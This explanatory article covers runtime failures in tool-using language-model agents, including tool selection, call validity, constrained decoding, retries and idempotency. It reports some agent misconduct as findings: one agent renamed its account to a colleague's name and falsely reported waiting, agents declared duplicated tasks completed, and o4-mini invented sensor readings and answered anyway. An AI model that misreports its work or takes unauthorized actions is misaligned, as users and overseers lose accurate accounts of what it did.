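# Runtime failures when a language model chooses its tools and decides when to stop

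## Fixed pipelines and loops steered by a model

Programmers build software around language models, which take in text and produce more text, in two main ways. In a fixed pipeline, the programmer sets the order of the steps and the points where the program ends, and the model at most fills in text along the way. In an agent, the model runs in a loop, and its output determines what the program does next and whether it continues. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, makes the same distinction but calls a fixed pipeline a "workflow".

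By late 2026 agents do many kinds of work. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) covers assistants for shopping, flight operations, medicine, trading, scientific discovery and programming. A coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex reads files, runs commands and edits a programmer's code, and one request can set off hundreds of separate actions (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

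A much smaller job can show how the two designs differ. A shop has charged a customer's card twice for one order. She asks for a refund of one charge and an email to confirm it. The software that handles her message can call three functions: `list_charges` returns a customer's recent charges, `refund_charge` refunds a given amount of a charge, and `send_email` sends a message.

### What passes between the model and the code around it

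Language models work on tokens, which are numbers standing for words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software uses those scores to pick one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

The text that the model receives at one step is its context. For the refund job, this includes the shop's instructions, a description of the three functions, the customer's message and a record of the steps so far. The model has no other record of the run. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that the context and the model's reply can take up together.

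A model cannot move money, because text is all it produces. What it can produce is a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments:

```
{"name": "refund_charge",
 "arguments": {"charge_id": "ch_102", "amount": 4900}}
```

Ordinary code, called the harness, sends the context to the model, reads the reply, runs any function called in the reply and adds the result to the context. The model receives a schema for each available function, which is a formal description of its name, arguments and argument types. Because every function call passes through the harness, the harness can also block a call.

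### The loop

The core of an agent fits in ten lines.

```
1   context = [instructions, tool_schemas, user_request]
2   for step in 1 .. MAX_STEPS:
3       reply = model(context)
4       context.append(reply)
5       if reply has no tool calls:
6           return reply
7       for call in reply.tool_calls:
8           context.append(run(call.name, call.arguments))
9       if tokens(context) > LIMIT: context = compact(context)
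10  return "step limit reached"
```

When the customer's message arrives, line 1 puts it in the context after the instructions and the schemas. At the first step, the model replies with a call to `list_charges`. Line 5 finds a tool call, so the loop continues. Line 8 runs the function and appends the result, which lists two $49.00 charges made a minute apart, `ch_101` and `ch_102`. At the second step, the harness sends the model the whole context again, now with the two charges, and the model replies with the refund request shown above. The payment system confirms the refund. At the third step, the model writes the email inside a call to `send_email`. The fourth reply is plain text telling the customer what has happened. It contains no tool call, so line 6 ends the run.

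That makes four model replies and three tool calls, in an order the code doesn't specify. The ten lines contain nothing about refunds, so the same loop would book a flight or repair a program if given other instructions and schemas.

A reply can also contain several calls. The model might issue the refund and email calls together, which saves a step but means it writes the email before the refund has gone through.

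Here is a fixed pipeline for the same job:

```
1   charges = list_charges(customer)
2   pair = find_duplicate(charges)   # same amount, within an hour
3   if pair is None: return pass_to_staff(customer)
4   refund_charge(pair.second.id, in_cents(pair.second.amount))
5   text = model("Write a short email confirming this refund.", pair)
6   send_email(customer, text)
7   return "done"
```

This program also uses a language model, at line 5, but the model's output goes into the body of an email and doesn't affect which line runs next. A pipeline can give the model's output some influence over which code runs and still be fixed. In the pattern Anthropic calls routing, a model classifies the incoming message and the code sends it down one of several branches, all written by the programmer.

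The pipeline is too rigid to handle a customer whose two charges fell on different days or different cards, so she ends up with the shop's staff. An agent might resolve her case without their help. Anthropic recommends agents for this kind of problem, where nobody can predict the number of steps or hardcode the path.

### Where the loop came from

The design dates from October 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted Google's PaLM model with a few worked examples that alternated written thoughts with actions and their results. For question answering, the model had three actions: search Wikipedia, look up a string on the page, and `finish[answer]`, which ended the run. Everything was plain text that a small program had to interpret. Including the thoughts raised accuracy only slightly, from 25.7 to 27.4 percent, on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several Wikipedia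 passages. On a text-based household game, the best ReAct runs beat systems trained by imitation by 34 percentage points. *ReAct* capped the loop at seven steps on one question set and five on another because more steps did not help. In some runs, the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that had been further trained to detect when a function was needed and to answer with its arguments in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. In one example, a model turned a request to invite a friend for coffee into a call to `send_email`. On the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison described it as "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern".

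### Three decisions that change hands

In the loop, the model makes three decisions that the programmer makes in the pipeline. It makes them only in the sense that its output determines what the code does.

One decision is which tool to run and with what arguments. In the pipeline, a line's position in the code determines this, while in the loop the model's reply at line 3 determines it and line 8 runs the tool.

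The model also decides when to stop. Line 5 is ordinary code, but it tests a property of the model's reply. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) used the documentation of seventeen agent frameworks, the software kits from which programmers assemble harnesses, to identify what ends the loop in each. In thirteen it is a signal that the model generates, in three it is a condition that code computes, and one did not document its normal exit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's kits stop when a reply contains no tool call, as in line 5. Hugging Face's smolagents has the model call a special tool named `final_answer`, and CAMEL's loop searches the reply for a marker phrase. The researchers picked the seventeen for variety, so the count doesn't estimate market share, but it does show that the arrangement is common. Most harnesses also set a limit of their own, like the step limit in line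 2. The researchers read source code too, and found that Home Assistant, a home automation program, allowed 10 rounds of tool calls and OpenHands, a coding agent, allowed 500 steps.

Harnesses differ in how much control they give the model over what stays in the context. Even the simplest loop gives it some, because line 4 makes every reply an input to later steps. ReAct relied on this. Its thoughts changed nothing in the outside world and served only to alter the context from which the next action would come. The model's tool calls also determine which results line 8 brings in.

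Designs differ at line 9. A harness can drop the oldest messages by a rule, so that the programmer still chooses what to remove. Or it can replace the history with a summary written by the model, which is one form of compaction. Bolin reports that in an early version of Codex, the user had to type a command to get the summary. Codex now compacts the conversation automatically once it passes a set number of tokens, so code decides when to shorten it, while the remaining text comes from the model's side.

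The classification of agent failures in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) matches these decisions fairly well. It has groups for actions (a mismatched action, a faulty invocation), control flow (stopping too early, failing to stop when it should, looping) and reasoning, which includes missing or wrong context. The reasoning group matches less closely, since a model can reason badly from good context.

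### The number of steps and the set of paths

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one pass through the loop as

S_r → Y_r → A_r → O_r → S_(r+1)

Here S_r is the state at round r, which consists of the goal, the history, any retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The model generates the output Y_r from the part of the state that reaches its context. The harness parses Y_r into an action A_r, the tool returns an observation O_r, and the action and observation together produce the next state.

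Chance enters at Y_r. The software usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, with the probability of token i given by

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the model's score for the token and T, the temperature, is a setting that flattens or sharpens the odds. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for an invented support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At T = 1 the probabilities come to 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. More than a third of runs on the same message would therefore open with something other than the favorite. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the favorite's share to 0.869.

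The length of the run becomes a random variable too. Let N be the step at which the model stops, and q_r the probability that it stops at step r, having got that far. Then

P(N = n) = q_n × (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_(n−1))

There is nothing to estimate in the pipeline because each branch has a fixed length. For a good refund agent making one call at a time, q, the probability of stopping at a given step, would be near 0 for the first three steps and near 1 at the fourth. If q is too high early on, some customers get a message but no refund. The run continues unnecessarily if q stays low after the email has gone out. With q at 0.25 for every step, the average run would last the correct four steps, but a quarter of runs would end at the first reply and about 3 percent would continue past twelve steps.

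The length of a run also depends on what goes wrong during it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

The pipeline has two paths, one that sends the customer to the staff and one that gives her a refund and an email. Tool failures add a few more, but a tester can still list them all. In the loop, with three tools, one call per step and a limit of ten steps, there are 88,573 possible sequences of tool names alone. Once the arguments are included, there are far too many sequences to list. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible texts of just twenty tokens. The pipeline's email has that many possible wordings too, but they all lead to line 6. In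 the loop, any text the model writes becomes part of the context and can change the next call.

Even if the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, the sequence of calls is not fixed in advance. The next call still depends on what the tools return, and charges, customers and databases change from day to day.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study reliable computing have long distinguished between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the error's actual or supposed cause.

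Suppose the description of `refund_charge` omits that amounts are in cents. The list of charges shows $49.00, so the model requests a refund of 49. The request is well formed, so the payment system refunds 49 cents and returns "ok". The fault is the missing unit in the description. The error is in the context, which now falsely implies that $49 was refunded. The failure occurs when the customer, promised $49 by email, receives 49 cents.

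Many errors never become failures. Had the payment system returned "refunded $0.49", the model might have requested the remaining $48.51, and the customer would have received all her money. A fault can also lie dormant, as the missing word does on runs where the model happens to write 4900. In the pipeline, by contrast, line 4 converts to cents either always or never, so a single test with a real amount exposes the mistake. Faults can also occur in the harness. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) lists truncated prompts and wrong token counts among the defects at the boundary between the framework and the model provider.

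Wang, Wen and colleagues analyze a run in which the fault, the error and the failure were far apart. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. The fault was the choice to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. The error was the false information in the agent's context that Alex had received the question. The failure, 22 minutes in, was that no server was running and an account still had the wrong name.

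In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, the same researchers placed the median fault 18 percent of the way through the run, with a median gap of 67 percent of the run before the symptom became visible. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact figures may be imprecise. Still, in 37 of the 88 runs that people had also labeled, the fault the model identified came before the step those people had marked as decisive. Someone who repairs an agent at the step where the symptom appears will often be repairing the wrong step.

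## Choosing a tool and writing a valid call

The refund run needed three tool calls, and a model can get calls like these wrong in four ways. It can pick the wrong tool, for example by using `send_email` to ask the billing staff for a refund that `refund_charge` would have made at once. It can skip a necessary call and email the customer about a refund it never requested. It can make an unnecessary call, such as refunding a duplicate charge when the customer only asked whether the shop refunds them. Or it can write a malformed call that doesn't parse or doesn't match the tool's schema.

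A model that avoids one of these errors can still be prone to another. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested small models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark that compares a model's calls with the expected ones. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the expected call in 55.5 percent of cases and Mistral-7B in 54.5 percent. But when no available tool fitted the request, Llama correctly made no call 79 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for Mistral.

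Larger models do better but still make mistakes. On 309 items from the same leaderboard, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) scored Claude Sonnet 5 at 84.5 percent and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 86.4, a gap well within the margin of error of about 4 points. The models wrote those calls as JSON, but the paper also tested them on writing short programs that called the tools. On 52 tasks that chained between 2 and 20 calls, switching from JSON to programs raised Sonnet 5's score from 80.8 to 96.2 percent. But on requests for several parallel calls, programs lowered accuracy by an average of 14.1 points across the models.

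### Picking from a long list

A model may call a tool that doesn't exist. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* that small models often invent a plausible name instead of using the one in the schema. To adapt the schema to the model, they gave the model a tool's description, asked it 32 times for a suitable name, and adopted the name with the most close variants among its answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut invented names by 80 percent and confusion between real tools with similar functions by 24 percent.

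That kind of confusion gets worse as the list of tools grows. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, Gillespie and Perry (2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tools of a working office assistant, which has 584 tools, including several each for email, writing and project tracking. A typical request was "email the team about Monday's deadline", which doesn't specify Gmail or Outlook. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen tools that are valid) with recall (the share of valid tools that the model chose). GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 58.2 percent with 51 tools to 42.1 percent with all 584, and across the three models F1 fell by 16 to 23 points. When the request named the tool, F1 stayed above 90 percent at every list size.

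Part of the drop comes from the scoring. In the full catalog the average request had 3.2 valid tools, up from 1.6, so a model that picked only one valid tool lost recall for missing the others. But precision also fell, from 68 to 60 percent, and the increase in valid tools can't explain that.

A common remedy is to have code compare the request with each tool's description and send the model only a shortlist of the closest matches. With 20 tools on the list, F1 on the full catalog rose by 10 to 11 points. Without the shortlist, the models often sent specific requests to general-purpose tools. The shortlist cut those tools' share of GPT-5.4's choices from 19 to 4 percent. On 1,435 requests from real users, GPT-5.4's score rose from 27.9 to 44.4 percent. However, the shortlist omitted the right tool for about 9 percent of requests, so the model could not call it.

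Kher, DK and colleagues at Microsoft also found in *TRACER* (2026) that GPT-5.4 often chose a general tool when a specialized one was expected. When shown 128 tools, it picked the expected tool on 57.2 percent of steps. On steps that called for one of five specialized order tools, it called the general `get_order_details` 36.4 percent of the time. In one case, a customer asked for a prepaid return label and the model tried to start a return. The researchers built a shortlister that selects tools based on which calls came next in past successful runs. Showing the model only five tools per step raised its accuracy to 61.9 percent.

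The gain disappeared when GPT-5.4 completed whole turns by itself. Its success rate was 58.3 percent with the best shortlist and 58.2 percent with the full list. One early miss could lead to a sequence of calls unlike any in past runs, and the shortlister worked badly on such sequences. The step scores also count any order of calls except the recorded one as wrong, so they may exaggerate how much the choice of tool affects the outcome.

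Small models perform worse with even modestly long lists of tools. In *Try, Check and Retry*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant tools to two benchmarks so that each request came with 20 tools. The average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 55.2 to 29.5 percent, while that of the larger Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 68.4 to 63.9. For more capable models, overlap between tools seems to hurt performance more than the number of tools, at least until the schemas fill the context window. In a test of only ten tasks in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), a Qwen agent solved nine with 42 tools and nine with 200. With 2,000 tools, the schemas no longer fit in the context window and the agent could not run.

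### Three levels of validity

Once the model has chosen a tool, its call can be valid at three levels: it parses, it fits the schema, and it is the right call. For example, the schema for `refund_charge` might require the amount to be a whole number.

| Arguments the model writes | Parses | Fits the schema | Right call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"charge_id": "ch_102", "amount": 49` | no | no | no |
| `{"charge_id": "ch_102", "amount": "$49.00"}` | yes | no | no |
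| `{"charge_id": "ch_102", "amount": 49}` | yes | yes | no |
| `{"charge_id": "ch_102", "amount": 4900}` | yes | yes | yes |

Any harness can check that a call parses and matches its schema with a few lines of general-purpose code, but it needs facts about the shop to check that the call is right. Code could confirm that the charge exists, that it belongs to this customer and that the refund is no larger than the charge, but a mistaken refund of 49 cents would still pass all of those checks.

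Output that fits a schema can still often be wrong. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, gave four models 300 invented restaurant orders and made their output fit a schema. Every output fit, but GPT-OSS 120B, the best of the four, got only 81.3 percent of the orders exactly right. Qwen3-30B got 30.7 percent, and Gemma-2-2B got 2 percent. One customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and Qwen3 put avocado in both. Another mentioned a peanut allergy and asked for satay noodles, and Gemma accepted the order. The scoring counted even a missing default size as a failure, so many of these errors would have done no harm. But in 41.7 percent of all cases, Gemma accepted an order that it should have refused or queried.

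### When every tool works

Runs can also fail when nearly every call in them is valid. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) connected six models to software that monitors ultrasonic metal welding, a process used to join battery parts. The software uses the sensor signals from one weld, called a cycle, to classify the welding equipment as new, worn or damaged. The models answered questions about batches of cycles, such as which of eight cycles shows the most wear, or which cycle is the first where the equipment is no longer new. A short script can answer all of these questions exactly.

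The researchers computed the correct answers from the same monitoring software. If the software was wrong about a weld, an agent that repeated its result still got full marks. A wrong answer could therefore come only from what the researchers call orchestration: choosing the tools, applying them to the right cycles, deciding when to stop and combining the results.

Each model attempted six tasks three times in July 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 got all 18 attempts right. OpenAI's o4-mini got 17, gpt-4.1-mini 12 and gpt-4.1 only 7, or 39 percent. The researchers then reran four of the tasks with fuller logs, for 72 attempts in all, and traced each of the 15 failures. All 15 lay in orchestration, as the design ensured, but the logs reveal how the agents went wrong:

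- In ten failures, the agent never looked up the cycle that decided the answer.
- In four, it had the deciding value and still gave the wrong answer.
- In one, it kept making malformed calls and then answered anyway.

The two GPT-4.1 models produced 13 of the 15, and nine of those followed the same pattern. An agent must call `load_cycle` before it can read a cycle's data. The tools that read the data take no cycle number, so they use whichever cycle the agent loaded last. In these nine runs, the agent loaded all eight cycles before reading anything, so its readings came from the eighth. The agent then named the first cycle on the list. In one task, gpt-4.1 did this on all three attempts, using only 9 of its 60 permitted calls.

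Each of those load calls was valid by itself. The error came from issuing them together, as the refund agent might do with its refund and its email. In October the researchers turned off parallel calls, so that each reply could contain only one call. gpt-4.1 then got all 60 attempts right, compared with 25 of 60 under the default setting. The researchers are now testing whether a reading tool that takes the cycle number as an argument also prevents the error.

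The malformed calls came from o4-mini. The tool `per_sensor_summary` takes no arguments, but in seven of eight calls the model supplied invented sensor readings, and the harness rejected each of those calls with an explicit error. The model had a real summary for only one cycle, but it still named one of the eight cycles as having the largest signal.

Newer models also made some mistakes when the researchers reworded the questions. Opus 4.7 gave 9 wrong answers out of 27 on a question where several cycles were practically tied, because it chose based on differences of a few billionths instead of applying the rule for ties. The study covered only one factory process and one awkward set of tools, so its results can't be used to rank models in general. But they show that checking the tools, or checking each call separately, would have missed most of these failures.

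### Ruling out tokens

Malformed calls are the one error that software can largely prevent. Constrained decoding does this at the moment when the software picks each token. Beforehand, the software turns the schema into a set of states. Each state stands for a position in the format and comes with a list of the tokens that can follow. Then, for every token of the reply:

1. The model scores every token as usual.
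2. The software looks up the current state and sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so these tokens get a probability of 0.
3. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, whose probabilities now add up to 1.
4. It moves to the state that follows that token.

Suppose the model has written `{"name": "` and the schema allows only the shop's three tools. The probabilities here are invented.

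| Next token | Before the mask | Allowed | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue` | 0.55 | no | 0 |
| `refund` | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| `send` | 0.06 | yes | 0.15 |
| `list` | 0.04 | yes | 0.10 |
| all others | 0.05 | no | 0 |

The most likely token was the start of `issue_refund`, a tool the shop doesn't have. The mask removes it, and the software divides the probability of each allowed token by their total, 0.40. If the software picks `refund`, only `_charge` can come next, followed by the fixed punctuation and field names up to `"charge_id": "`. The charge ID can be almost any text, but only digits can follow `"amount":`.

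The call is certain to parse and fit the schema unless the reply hits its token limit partway through. But the mask permits both 4900 and 49, since both consist of digits. It also permits the wrong charge, or a refund for someone who only asked a question.

The benefit of constrained decoding therefore depends on how often the model gets the format wrong. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time in Verma's tests, and constrained decoding did not change their accuracy. Qwen3-8B wrote valid calls 84.5 percent of the time. Constrained decoding raised that to 100 percent, but accuracy rose only from 52 to 57.5 percent, so most of the calls it repaired were still wrong in some other way.

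Gains are larger where format errors are common. On a tool-use benchmark with 568 tools, Lee and colleagues raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool from 49.5 to 78.1 percent, largely by eliminating such errors. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) adapts the method to models that fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. One of these, Dream-7B, improved from 63.9 to 71.5 percent on function calls.

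The constraint also has drawbacks. Verma found that it slowed text generation by 5 to 27 percent. On school mathematics problems, forcing the answer into JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Only asking for JSON in the prompt did far less harm, and accuracy rose for two of the three models. These were mathematics answers, not tool calls, but the difference between models is a good reason to test a constraint on the model that will use it.

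### When the mask removes a choice

Requiring a model to choose from a list of permitted tool names can make it call a tool when none fits. Lee and colleagues tested this on requests that no available tool fitted, where the right answer was "None". Qwen2.5-3B declined correctly 83.6 percent of the time when it wrote freely, but only 60.9 percent when it had to pick from a list, even though the list included "None". The researchers suspect that the list biases the model toward naming a tool. Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed, however, and two Llama models declined correctly more often with the list than without it.

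*Repair, Not Improvement* (by a different Lee, 2026) looked at the problem more closely with three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean. The list made the models correctly decline less often in four of the six combinations of model and language, by 29.5 points in the worst case, and did not clearly help in the other two. In all six, the models got better at choosing the right tool when there was one.

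Constrained decoding also shortens the reply, so Lee ran a third condition in which the model wrote freely but had to stop after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit lowered the rate of correct refusals by 20 points, and adding the list raised it by 19.5. Across the experiment, the list turned 698 wrong answers on these requests into correct refusals, and 545 of those replies had contained no readable answer. The list made answers readable, but there is little sign that it improved the model's judgment about when to act.

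A constraint on the format of the final answer can also block tool calls the job needs. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a production agent whose final answers had to fit a JSON schema. The software enforced the schema by applying a mask to every reply, including those in which the model would have called a tool. These models begin a tool call with a special marker, which the schema didn't allow, so they couldn't make any calls. The agent still returned valid JSON, but without having looked anything up. The researchers restored the calls by applying the mask only to the final answer.

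The same separation should help with forced calls. A harness can let the model decide whether to call a tool, then apply the mask only once a call has begun.

### Fifty calls at 1 percent

Without constrained decoding, even a low rate of malformed calls matters in a long run. If each call has a probability p of being malformed, and the errors are independent, the probability that a run of n calls contains at least one is

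1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of calls are malformed and the errors are independent, a run of 50 calls has a 1 − 0.99^50 chance, or a little over 39 percent, of containing at least one malformed call. At 500 calls, the chance is 99.3 percent. For 99 percent of 50-call runs to have no malformed calls, the rate per call would have to be at most about 1 in 5,000.

It is convenient to assume that calls fail independently, but the assumption is often poor. Calls in the same run share the same schemas, so a confusing description can spoil every call to one tool. Each malformed call also stays in the context, where the model may copy it in the next call. The seven arguments that o4-mini invented seem much more likely to come from one misunderstanding than from seven separate errors. When the researchers reworded that question in nine ways, the model invented arguments in all nine versions, on 87 calls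 in total.

When malformed calls cluster, fewer runs contain an error, but those runs are much harder to rescue. Suppose that half the calls are malformed in one run out of 50, and none are in the other 49. The overall error rate is still 1 percent, but only 2 percent of runs contain an error, compared with 39 percent if errors were independent. In the bad runs, a second attempt at a failed call fails half the time instead of one time in a hundred.

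### What to do with a malformed call

A harness that receives a malformed call can reject it, repair it or ask the model again.

Rejecting a malformed call means running nothing and either ending the run or passing the case to a person. This avoids sending money by mistake, but the customer may wait days for a refund because of one missing bracket. For fields where an error could do harm, Li recommends refusing the order and asking the customer to clarify rather than repairing it automatically.

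Repair is quick and needs no further model reply. It is fairly safe when the text has only one sensible reading, such as when the model puts quotation marks around 4900. Other repairs require guessing. If code strips the dollar sign and the decimals from "$49.00", the customer gets 49 cents instead of $49. Closing the brackets in the first row of the validity table could also produce a wrong amount, because the model may have been partway through writing 4900.

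Replacing an invented tool name with the closest real one doesn't help much either. When Lee and colleagues had code do this, accuracy rarely rose by more than a point on one benchmark. Results varied on another, and in one case Qwen2.5-3B fell from 12.4 to 4.8 percent. A wrong replacement does little harm if the tool only looks something up, as `list_charges` does, but calling `refund_charge` by mistake can send money to the wrong place.

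Asking again means returning the error to the model as the result of its call. The model often has the information it needs to correct the mistake, and the harness doesn't have to guess the correction. However, each attempt uses a step, and the harness needs to limit attempts because a model that keeps repeating the error could loop indefinitely. An error message also doesn't guarantee that the model will change its approach, as o4-mini's seven rejected calls show.

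Changing what the model sees before asking it again can help. Chen and colleagues split the tools into small groups and have the model propose a call from each. Code discards any call with an unknown tool name, wrong or missing arguments, or values of the wrong type. The model then chooses again, seeing only the tools whose calls passed these checks. With 20 tools per request, this method raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score from 29.5 to 54.6 percent, but one decision can take up to seven model replies.

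## What the model does when a tool fails

A valid call can still fail because a server is overloaded, a password has expired or a connection has dropped. After the error comes back, the model's next reply determines whether the run repeats the call, changes it or gives up. The right choice depends on the error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguish four kinds, which in the refund job might look like this:

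| Kind of error | Example | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | `list_charges` returns "too many requests, try again shortly" | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | `refund_charge` returns "amount must be a whole number of cents" | Call again with the corrected value |
| Unrecoverable | `refund_charge` returns "this account may not issue refunds" | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | `refund_charge` returns "charge not found" | Depends on the context |

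In the last row, the model may have miscopied the charge ID, or the charge may belong to another account. The advice in the first row has an exception, because repeating a call that moves money can do harm.

### A refund that times out

Suppose part of an order arrived damaged, and the agent requests a $10 refund on a $49 charge. The harness waits 30 seconds for a reply, gives up and appends "timeout" to the context. Three different things could have happened:

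- The request never reached the payment system.
- The refund went through, but the confirmation got lost on the way back.
- The request is still waiting in a queue and will go through later.

The model sees the same word in every case. If it repeats the call, the customer gets her $10 in the first case and $20 in the other two. (A full refund carries less risk, because a payment system can reject a second full refund of the same charge. Most email systems will happily send the same message twice.)

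A careful agent would look at the customer's charges before trying again. That works if the refund has already gone through, but a request in a queue doesn't show up in the list. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved that no amount of checking solves this problem. (This is a different Li from the one who tested restaurant orders.)

The proof compares two cases in which the request times out at time t₀. In the first case, the request will never take effect, so the agent can finish the job only by sending it again. Suppose it always does so within a time T. In the second case, the original request will take effect at t₀ + δ, and a completed refund takes a further time λ to appear in the list. Every check gives the same result in both cases until t₀ + δ + λ. So if δ is greater than T + λ, the agent sends the request again in the second case too, and the customer gets two refunds.

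Li then measured how often this happens, using simulated services for billing, email, social media posts and software releases. A ledger recorded every action that took effect. The nine models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, two of the stronger models of autumn 2026. The table gives the percentage of runs in which an agent duplicated an action.

| What happened to the request | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
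|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, at least in part, but the agent saw a timeout or an error | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 25 | 68 | 71 |
| The network delivered it twice | 74 | 74 | 75 |

The stronger models checked before retrying, which was enough in the first row. In the second row the check misled them because it found nothing. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a delayed request still duplicated it. In the third row the tool reported success, so the model had no error to respond to.

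Agents duplicated fewer actions when they had no way to check what had happened. In those cases they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had happened. The stronger models duplicated only 13 percent of such actions, compared with about 30 percent when they could check for themselves. The agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, so users would rarely have learned of the mistake from it.

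### Making a repeat harmless

Payment companies solved this problem long before language models by using idempotency keys, which are labels that callers attach to their requests. The service carries out only the first request with a given key and returns the original result for any repeat.

```
{"name": "refund_charge",
 "arguments": {"charge_id": "ch_102", "amount": 1000,
               "idempotency_key": "ch_102-damaged-item"}}
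```

If this call times out, the agent can send exactly the same call again. If the first request never arrived, the second refunds $10. If the first went through, the second only returns the confirmation. If the first is still in a queue, the second refunds $10 and the first does nothing when it arrives.

At first, only a few of Li's simulated services accepted keys. When Li extended support to every action that needed a key, agents used keys in 98 percent of runs without being told to. The share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 percent. In every remaining case, the agent either sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it retried, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. The harness can prevent both mistakes by generating one key for each intended action and reusing it on retries.

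Waiting is a good substitute only when the service guarantees a short maximum delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking cut duplicates to 1 percent. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, 16 percent of runs still had a duplicate after a wait of up to an hour.

Other safeguards in the harness made errors more common. Many programs automatically retry a failed request without telling the model. In Li's tests, this lowered the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72 to 50 percent, because the harness repeated the action before the model could check. Another safeguard was a notice to the model that the harness would check before allowing any repeat. With this notice, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator about delayed requests in 3 percent of runs, down from 12 percent, and its duplicates on those requests rose from 50 to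 71 percent.

### Where the error appears in the conversation

Retrying a tool that only reads data is safe, but many smaller models don't do it. Woo and colleagues tested whether the place where an error appears affects what a model does next. They used 13 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

In the first experiment, the error either stayed in the tool's result or moved to a note at the end of the user's message. The note replaced the original call and result, and stated which call had failed, its arguments and the error. Some notes also included a sentence of advice, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." Each figure below is the percentage of 60 cases in which the model took the right action.

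| Model and right action | Error in tool result | Note | Note with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: retry after a transient error | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: retry after a transient error | 37 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: retry after a transient error | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B: stop after an unrecoverable error | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: stop after an unrecoverable error | 100 | 30 | 100 |
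| Llama-3.1-8B: stop after an unrecoverable error | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When the error stayed in the tool's result, five of the six models in the main experiment retried after a transient error at most 37 percent of the time. They look cautious in the lower half of the table mainly because they gave up after almost any error. The bare note made them retry, but two of them then also retried when they should have stopped, which the added advice corrected.

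Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem and kept calling tools regardless of the error. It made another call in all 60 cases even when told "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers left the failed call in the conversation and added a new user message after it. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B was also sensitive to where the note appeared. It stopped correctly 95 percent of the time when the error was in the tool's result, 2 percent when the note replaced the failed call, and 100 percent when the note followed the failed call in a new message. The researchers don't know what inside the model causes this, but a harness that removes failed calls from the context could clearly lead to more unwanted calls.

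They then built software that recognizes errors and adds the note in a new message, leaving the failed call in place. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, the software raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the smaller models' gain came from transient errors, where Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 3 to 43 percent.

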